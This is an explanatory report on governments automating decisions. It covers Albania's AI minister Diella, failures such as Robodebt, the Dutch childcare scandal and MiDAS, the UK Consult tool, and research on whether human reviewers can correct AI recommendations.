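Diella's new title as minister did not change what the software could do. In February, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still technically a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. That month, Diella won an innovation award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai from more than 1,500 entries, but the award recognises forward-looking projects and is not evidence about its work on tenders. In May, Brojka believed that the government would buy a separate AI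 system for procurement. Brojka regards the announcement of an AI minister as political communication that borders on public relations.

Diella has appeared on a screen in parliament and at public events, and on 17 November 2026 it introduced a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, as JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports. The procurement system was at an early stage, and Rama said at the launch that Albania was ready to start building it, according to the official text in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

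Under the plan, firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would use a file on each business drawn from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, sets a target of autumn, apparently in 2027, for bringing AI into procurement. Until then, nobody can test whether Diella makes tenders more honest.

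### The investigation into the agency behind Diella

AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, also manages Albania's public databases and much of its digital infrastructure. In December 2025 an anti-corruption investigation led to restrictions on eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). The two officials were under house arrest, but prosecutors had not formally charged them by January, according to a *New York Times* story that Koha reprinted. Rama responded that "we have to wait and see".

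Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, allegations that remain unproven, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In early October 2026 the agency's former director was still under investigation, but the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month, as Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports. A week later the investigation was still active, and police had arrested a businessman as part of it in late August, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

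ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) centred its account of Diella's first anniversary on the irony of a corruption scandal around a minister meant to be incorruptible. The case exposes a gap in the argument for such a minister, though it is not evidence that Diella itself did anything wrong. Even if the courts cleared everyone involved, the people who write the software's instructions, choose its data and award the contracts to build it could still take bribes, although the software cannot.

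### Could AI clean up procurement?

A corrupt official can rig a tender before any bids are scored by writing a specification that only a friend's company meets. A system that scores every bid perfectly will then pick that company. Rama's plan addresses this by having Diella supervise specifications too. Diella would first have to learn what a suspicious specification looks like, and past tenders are a risky source of examples. Brojka warns that a model trained on tenders with hidden corruption could learn to favour the firms that won them, while making the result look neutral.

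Brojka also cites more modest uses. Brazil's Alice system looks for signs of fraud in procurement, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to help with audits that would otherwise take many more people. Systems like these don't need to choose winning bidders, so a false alarm takes up an auditor's time rather than losing a company the contract. An expert Brojka interviewed thought AI could also limit outside influence on Albanian tenders, for instance by replacing vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers.

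Rama defended the country's record in November with several figures. Last year, officials negotiated 2.4% of procurement procedures without advertising them first, down from 31% in 2012. Contracts with only one bidder made up 23% of the total in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Small and medium-sized firms won 93% of contracts, about twice their share in the EU.

Diella cannot have caused these results, because it had no working role in procurement. If the figures are right, they are better evidence for ordinary reforms, such as bringing the procurement law into line with EU rules. They also mean that the future system will have to improve on a trend that began without it.

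There could also be serious corruption despite these figures. Prosecutors suspect people in the AKSHI case of using threats to manipulate bids. A tender with one serious bidder and two sham ones counts as having three bidders, which improves the single-bid figure. The figure for small firms measures their share of contracts, not of money. If small firms won 93 contracts worth €10,000 each and large firms won seven worth €1 million each, small firms would have 93% of the contracts but only about 12% of the money.

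Rama's strongest defence of Diella is a clear statement of hybrid governance. He said at the United Nations on 25 September 2026 that the aim had never been to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy", and that every decision with public consequences needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account.

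His defence at the UN, which depends on people making the decisions, is harder to reconcile with his other promises. On 11 November he was aiming for a procurement process conducted entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. Six days later, the official account of the new model said that humans would still make the decisions. Both can be true if AI prepares every step and an official signs at the end, which would be level 2. But he had also promised tenders completely free of corruption, and that depended on taking people out of the decision, because an official who still decides can still be bribed.

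Despite this objection, the system would make crooked awards easier to spot if it published its recommendation before the official decided and the official had to explain any departure from it. That would not make tenders 100% clean, but it would be worthwhile, provided that the same people do not control both the recommendation and the explanation.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has already had to decide whom to sue over the use of her likeness. Bisha says the contract she signed in December 2024 allowed this use for only one year and only for the e-Albania chatbot. Nobody told her the avatar would become a minister, and she learned of the appointment while watching the new cabinet's presentation. She has asked for €1 million in damages and a court order suspending the use of her likeness during the case. The government says the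 claim has no basis and that the court must decide.

Bisha can't sue Diella, so her claim names the prime minister, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company. A law professor whom Shehu interviewed sees the dispute as mainly about personal data. Under Albanian law, a person's image and voice count as personal data, and using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. Her claim is therefore of a recognised kind, though the court may still reject it.

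A company that lost a tender because of an AI error might be worse off. Suppose the new system counts a loan in the company's accounts as a loss. Rama accepts that a person must answer for the decision, and the presidential decree behind Diella's appointment made him responsible for setting it up. As prime minister, he can answer to parliament for the whole project, but that does not get a bidder the contract it lost. The 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow AI to help draft tenders, support auctions and monitor contracts, and allow a complaints system to freeze and unfreeze a tender automatically. Brojka finds that they do not specify which institution is liable when the AI makes a mistake. If the software unfreezes the tender too early, the winner may have signed the contract before anyone has checked how the loan was counted.

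In Kazakhstan the same mistake could lead the fund to reject a good investment. The board is accountable to the government, the fund's only shareholder. The fund reviews its directors every year and can consider the results when deciding whether to keep them, which gives a human director a reason to read the accounts. SKAI has no fee or reputation to lose, so removing it would punish nobody. The human directors would have to answer for a decision it had advised and voted on, and they could reasonably ask for the right to inspect how it produced its advice and vote.

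In the UAE, a minister heads each ministry's AI team and answers to the prime minister for its results. People outside the government need a different protection, such as the right to have a person correct an AI agent's mistakes. The cabinet has approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and protect patients' rights. The announcement does not mention a similar law for the other services that agents will run, although a shopkeeper who is wrongly refused a licence by an agent may need one as much as a patient does.

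## What happened when public agencies automated decisions about people?

Agencies automated decisions about benefits long before anyone appointed an AI minister, and courts, auditors and parliaments have since investigated the worst results. Three of the best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, which Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. Robodebt and MiDAS applied simple rules that people had written, so they were not AI in the modern sense. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, but only to pick out applications for officials to examine.

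### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report a worker's pay to the tax office as a single total for the year. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, and they didn't disprove it, the government claimed money back.

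Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next 13. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
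| Benefit due on her actual pay | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed pay | A$50, not claimed | A$50 |

A supposed overpayment of A$450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights makes a debt of A$5,850, and the 10% penalty that the government could add raises it to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and her income was recorded correctly: her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, and she told Centrelink that she was earning nothing while out of work.

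Income averaging gives the right answer for somebody whose pay never changes, but people with steady pay all year are less likely to need benefits. Students are especially exposed to errors, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so averaging can spread pay from a summer job across months of study. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) concludes that the flaw in averaging should have been obvious to the ministers and senior public servants in charge.

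### From a caseworker to a web form

Centrelink had matched its records against tax data for years, but officials used mismatches only to decide which cases to investigate. The official inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the old procedure. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records.

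Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The department therefore treated a debt calculated from average income as owed unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

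The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, so that people would have to respond online. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so it should have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. Some had logged on and confirmed their correct yearly income without any warning that Centrelink would then average it.

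Under the levels of delegation used here, Robodebt moved from level 1, where software informs an official, to level 4, where the software decides and a person hears appeals. For many people it was close to level 5. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, argue that anyone without payslips for the period effectively could not contest their debt. They quote the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

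The software also had ordinary bugs. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice, much like the doubled month in the housing-benefit example. But fixing every bug would have left the averaging in place, because the software was applying the rules it was given. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the automation "a system of business rules".

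### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, the social services department's lawyers advised that averaging income might be unlawful because the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet had formal authority over the scheme, but the officials who wrote the proposal had much of the real authority because they decided what ministers would read.

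The last stage of the limited release had involved around 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week without having properly evaluated the earlier trials. By December newspapers were carrying many stories of people who could show their debts were wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining what averaging did. The government responded by attacking its critics in the media.

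In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's usability, transparency and testing (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017). But the social services department had first given the Ombudsman only a newer legal opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman asked for the 2014 advice, the department supplied it along with an untrue explanation of why that advice no longer applied.

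People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and the tribunal rejected averaging many times. But a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the government kept using averaging on several hundred thousand others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions and setting up a system to bring important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention.

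The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### What Robodebt's victims have received

The government cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected and agreed in 2020 to pay a further A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The victims secured far more after the royal commission used its powers to obtain thousands of documents, many of which their lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action then sought to reopen the case. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the first settlement and approved another worth up to A$548.5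 million, including A$475 million in compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They can usually choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

- People from whom the government took money they didn't owe can get A$1,750 without proving any loss.
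- Other eligible people can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them.
- An individual assessment can pay more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury, but requires evidence.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

In June the court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave an earlier date, before the end of 2026. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a bill that month to exempt the payments from certain rules. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that Omni Bridgeway, a litigation funder that helped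 pay for the attempt to reopen the case, was to receive A$35 million from the compensation fund and has appealed over its payout.

Estimates of the total cost vary with what they include. Murray and colleagues put it at A$565 million in 2023, before the new settlement. SBS News reports more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of that figure is money the government never had a right to. The scheme was meant to save money, but it lost money by either estimate.

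### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and could reclaim it later. Officials and courts treated entitlement as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the bill might have to repay the entire €10,000.

Officials had always checked some applications by hand. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in this model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official who receives a high-risk file without an explanation has to look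 for a reason, and under the all-or-nothing rule a missing receipt could be enough.

The model was only part of the scandal. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they used the same childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. People made those decisions and heard the appeals, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Unlike Robodebt's victims, Dutch parents had officials who looked at their files, but this helped them little while officials and judges applied the same harsh rule.

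The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017. Parents, a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament worked for several more years to reveal how far the problem went. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It had promised each affected parent at least €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 and were still assessing claims for further damage. Money cannot make up for all the harm the debts caused, as some families lost their homes.

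### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. Previously, when a worker's claim and an employer's records disagreed, staff investigated and had to judge whether the worker had lied. MiDAS took over both tasks. It sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used because her claim had ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, or picked the wrong answer, the system could find her guilty of fraud.

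Claimants in a federal lawsuit said that MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale, but the consequences in Michigan were harsher. The state demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A worker accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

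The agency stopped making automatic findings in 2015, after about two years, as claimants won appeals and lawyers prepared lawsuits. State auditors criticised it the following year. Its own review, completed in 2017, covered more than 62,000 findings of fraud:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

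Human involvement seems to have reduced errors a great deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The remaining error rate was still higher than any court would tolerate in fraud cases. Experiments on reviewers could show why people miss so many of a machine's errors.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. Compensation for the harm took longer, because the state argued that people could not sue it for damages under its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in 2022, and the state agreed that autumn to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in early 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

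Other American welfare programs had failures similar to MiDAS. Bunnell's *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* describes another Michigan program that cut off food assistance to more than 19,000 people because they appeared to have outstanding warrants, without proper notice or a hearing. In Colorado, investigators found over 900 mistakes in the state's benefits software, which had produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

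### Where automation worked

Denmark also uses employers' reports, but for a purpose they suit. Employers, banks and pension funds send their figures to the tax authority, which uses them to fill in people's tax returns and calculate what they owe. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested how reliable those figures were in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), using an experiment in which the authority thoroughly audited a random sample of taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and a great deal on income that people reported themselves. The experiment tested the reporting, not the software, but the automatic calculation depends on accurate reporting.

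Taxpayers can benefit as well as the tax office. Danish taxpayers used to enter their own gifts to charity to claim a deduction. In 2008 charities began reporting the gifts directly, and Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of people receiving the deduction roughly doubled. Many donors had evidently not claimed it before because doing so was a nuisance. An agency that uses matched data only to look for overpayments will miss people who, like these donors, receive less than they are entitled to.

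In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office, which is independent of the agencies it examines, reviewed automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's driving permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their treatment of similar cases more uniform. It also criticised them for doing too little to check that the decisions were correct, which matters because a fast and uniform system can still make the same mistake for everyone, as Robodebt did.

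These decisions all follow fairly precise rules, and most people receive roughly the decision they expected. None requires the software to decide whether somebody lied. The evidence therefore supports automating routine tax and benefit decisions, but it gives little support to automating accusations.

### Consult: a language model reads the public's letters

Governments now use language models for work that no one could reduce to rules. When British officials consult the public on a proposal, they often receive thousands of written replies, which someone has to read and summarize. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort them. A language model reads the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each reply to the themes it fits.

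Consult had its first live use in 2025, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials also reviewed every response by hand. Compared with their labels, the tool's labels had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the officials' labels that it found. If officials and Consult each placed 100 replies under "cost to small clinics", a score of 0.76 would mean that they agreed on 76. Consult would have missed 24 replies and wrongly added 24 others.

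That many errors would be terrible in a benefits decision, but they matter much less in a ranking of themes because the missed replies and the wrongly added ones partly cancel out. The developers reported that the disagreements hardly changed which themes ranked highest. People also disagree with each other about what a reply means, so a perfect score isn't realistic. But the team that built the tool ran this test, so an outside evaluation would be useful, particularly if it checked whether the errors fell more heavily on people who write in poor English.

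The savings look large. Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a reported cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool stays at level 1 because officials write the conclusions and ministers decide. But counting themes gives every reply the same weight. The December 2016 letter from the Australian Council of Social Service identified most of what was wrong with Robodebt, yet a count of themes would have treated it as one reply among thousands. Officials who save weeks of sorting should spend some of that time reading the replies that don't fit a theme.

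Agencies that want to use AI for more than sorting have little to guide them. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents based on language models. They looked for tests that used realistic public-sector tasks, covered a whole process instead of isolated questions, and reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all these criteria. They note that studies of the Dutch scandal and MiDAS often blame a focus on the moment of decision that neglected the steps before and after it. For example, an agent could score well at deciding claims even if it sent its letters to accounts that nobody opens.

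### Why the same data worked in one country and failed in another

Clear rules are not enough to make automation safe. Robodebt's rule was clear but unlawful, which the department could have discovered by taking its own lawyers' advice seriously. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was also clear, but it was cruel. Clear rules help because outsiders can find errors in them, provided that the agency publishes the rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, along with a plain explanation for the public. With Robodebt, one sentence about averaging would have let any casual worker see the problem. Publishing the code of a self-learning risk model would reveal much less, so the agency would also need to publish the model's error rates for different groups.

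Data can be accurate but unsuitable for a particular decision. An employer's yearly total is what Denmark needs to calculate a yearly tax, but Australia used the same kind of total to estimate people's fortnightly income. An agency that has bought or matched good data will be tempted to find more uses for them, and each new use needs its own test.

Robodebt treated silence as agreement, as Denmark's tax system does when a taxpayer ignores the return completed for her. The Danish practice is reasonable because the figures are nearly always right, the taxpayer can see them, and the year in question has only just ended. Critics rightly objected to the practice in Robodebt. Its figures were often wrong, its notices did not explain the calculation, and the payslips that could disprove it might be five years old. It can be fair to make people correct an automated decision when errors are rare and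 easy to correct. When an agency accuses someone of fraud, it should have to produce the evidence itself, because a wrong default does much more harm.

Appeals failed in different ways in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. Many Australians couldn't assemble a case, and when others won, the government ignored what the rulings meant for everyone else. Dutch parents reached court, but the court agreed with the tax authority. Some people in Michigan didn't learn they had been accused until the state took their tax refunds. All three systems would have met a requirement for a formal right of appeal. How fully an agency should explain its decisions is partly a question of legitimacy, but explanations also matter in practice because an unexplained debt is very hard to contest.

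Agencies should not wait for appeals to find out how often their software is wrong, because most people never appeal. They can pick cases at random and have officials investigate them as they did before automation, without seeing the software's answer. If Michigan had checked 20 of its fully automatic fraud findings this way, it would have found about 17 to be wrong.

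## Can human reviewers correct an AI's recommendations?

Michigan later reversed almost half of the unemployment fraud findings that people had helped its computer system make. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of overturning a correct recommendation. Many laws now rely on human review, so the frequency of each mistake matters.

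### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception covers decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards, which is how a tax or welfare agency can automate. Because the right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automation, an agency that has an official sign every recommendation can also argue that a person decided and the right doesn't apply.

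In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a score only informs a human decision. The case involved the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA said that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare office's risk score could legally count as the decision even though an official signs the letter. Because officials must have real authority over the decision, a court would want to know how often they depart from the score.

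The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess benefit claims. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

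Other countries are writing similar rules. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Malaysia has proposed a right to have an AI's decision reviewed by a person with the skill and power to reverse it. A Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026 forbids blocking or switching off the mechanisms people use to supervise AI.

### Green's two objections

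All of these rules assume that a competent person who is allowed to correct the machine will do so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that make this assumption. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

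Green's first objection is that people are bad at correcting an algorithm's recommendations. Police in London, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations of the algorithm's output can make people trust wrong advice more. But explanations can help if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check, according to work cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

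The second objection is that a promise of human review makes bad systems acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but someone senior had decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

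This second objection would stand even if reviewers were excellent, because no reviewer can repair a system that an agency should never have bought. The first objection is about evidence, and Green's own paper mentions a case that goes the other way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that scores calls about possible child neglect showed some wrong scores because of a fault, and staff overrode many of them. They had also heard what the caller said and could compare the score with that.

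### When does review add more errors than it removes?

Suppose an agency's AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year to grant or refuse a benefit, and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 150 errors. They also overturn 2% of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 190. The agency ends up with 540 errors, 40 more than if it had followed the AI every time.

The reviewers in this example are right 98% of the time when they look at a correct recommendation. They do harm because correct recommendations are so common. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if

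*cp* > *f*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. Reviewers who overturn 2% of the right recommendations must then catch more than 38% of the wrong ones. If they catch only 30%, they must overturn less than about 1.6% of the right ones.

The same reviewers would be valuable with a worse AI and useless with a better one:

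| Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Errors caught (30%) | Errors added (2%) | Errors after review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 | 8% |
| 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 | 38% |
| 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 | None is high enough |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed. An agency that upgrades its AI but keeps the same review procedure could therefore lose much of the benefit.

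Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If reviewers fix wrongful accusations of fraud but add small overpayments, 150 corrections may well outweigh 190 new mistakes. In the original example, review reduces total harm if each error it removes does, on average, over about 27% more harm than each error it adds. This is a good reason to have people review refusals and accusations more closely than approvals.

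For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple way to tell whether review reduces errors: more than half of the overrides have to be right.

### Experiments and judges

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best overview of the earlier experiments and pooled 106 of them. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better, as in the lower rows of the table. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, which are common in government.

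*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more reassuring results from experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, but 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which gave them an unusually good reason to be careful. Comparing the two advisers also cannot show whether participants trusted both too much.

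*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines real decisions by American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, the study compares judges who received similar cases by chance. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, and they overreacted less to striking events.

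In research that Green cites from several American jurisdictions, judges often detained people whom the tool would have released, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. A rule that protects judges' discretion protects these overrides as well as the good ones. Since a tenth of the judges did improve on the algorithm, it would be worth identifying the good reviewers before giving everyone the same power.

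### Clickworkers and cadets

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), to show how small details affect reviewers. In the trial, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each person saw ten tables and judged whether the AI's figures were correct. Some also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this extra work made them accept more wrong figures. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors, and participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age or education did.

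Agencies often create the same imbalance deliberately. Some require a written justification and a supervisor's sign-off to override a recommendation, but nothing to accept one. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives tired officials a reason to accept doubtful recommendations. Asking for written reasons for a random sample of accepted recommendations would reduce the imbalance.

The participants earned about £2 for the task and had no stake in emissions data, so officials might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports that guess. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four of the latter had experts work on tasks that matched their jobs. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker than among online workers.

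Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who were training for a job in which such mistakes can kill. The cadets did a task that 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries had already done. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

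In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

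Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but they can't show that it does. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and people who can do a task themselves need less advice. But skill in the practice rounds did not predict automation bias once the researchers took other factors into account, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

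The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The study counts 1,592, which suggests that it didn't exclude these people. The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because people can only switch to a wrong answer if their first answer was right.

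### Radiologists who were mostly right

The World Economic Forum article defends human reviewers by citing a study from the American hospital group Northwell, in which radiologists rejected an AI tool's result on roughly one scan in fifty and were usually right. The tool looked for blood clots in the lungs. According to the trade site DOTmed, specialists in chest imaging reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The radiologists were right in 85.6% of the cases in which only the AI saw a clot and in 89.8% of those in which only the radiologist did.

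Two percent of 32,501 scans is about 650 disagreements. The radiologists would have been right in roughly 577 and wrong in 73, preventing about eight errors for each one they caused. They easily passed the test that most of the bail judges failed.

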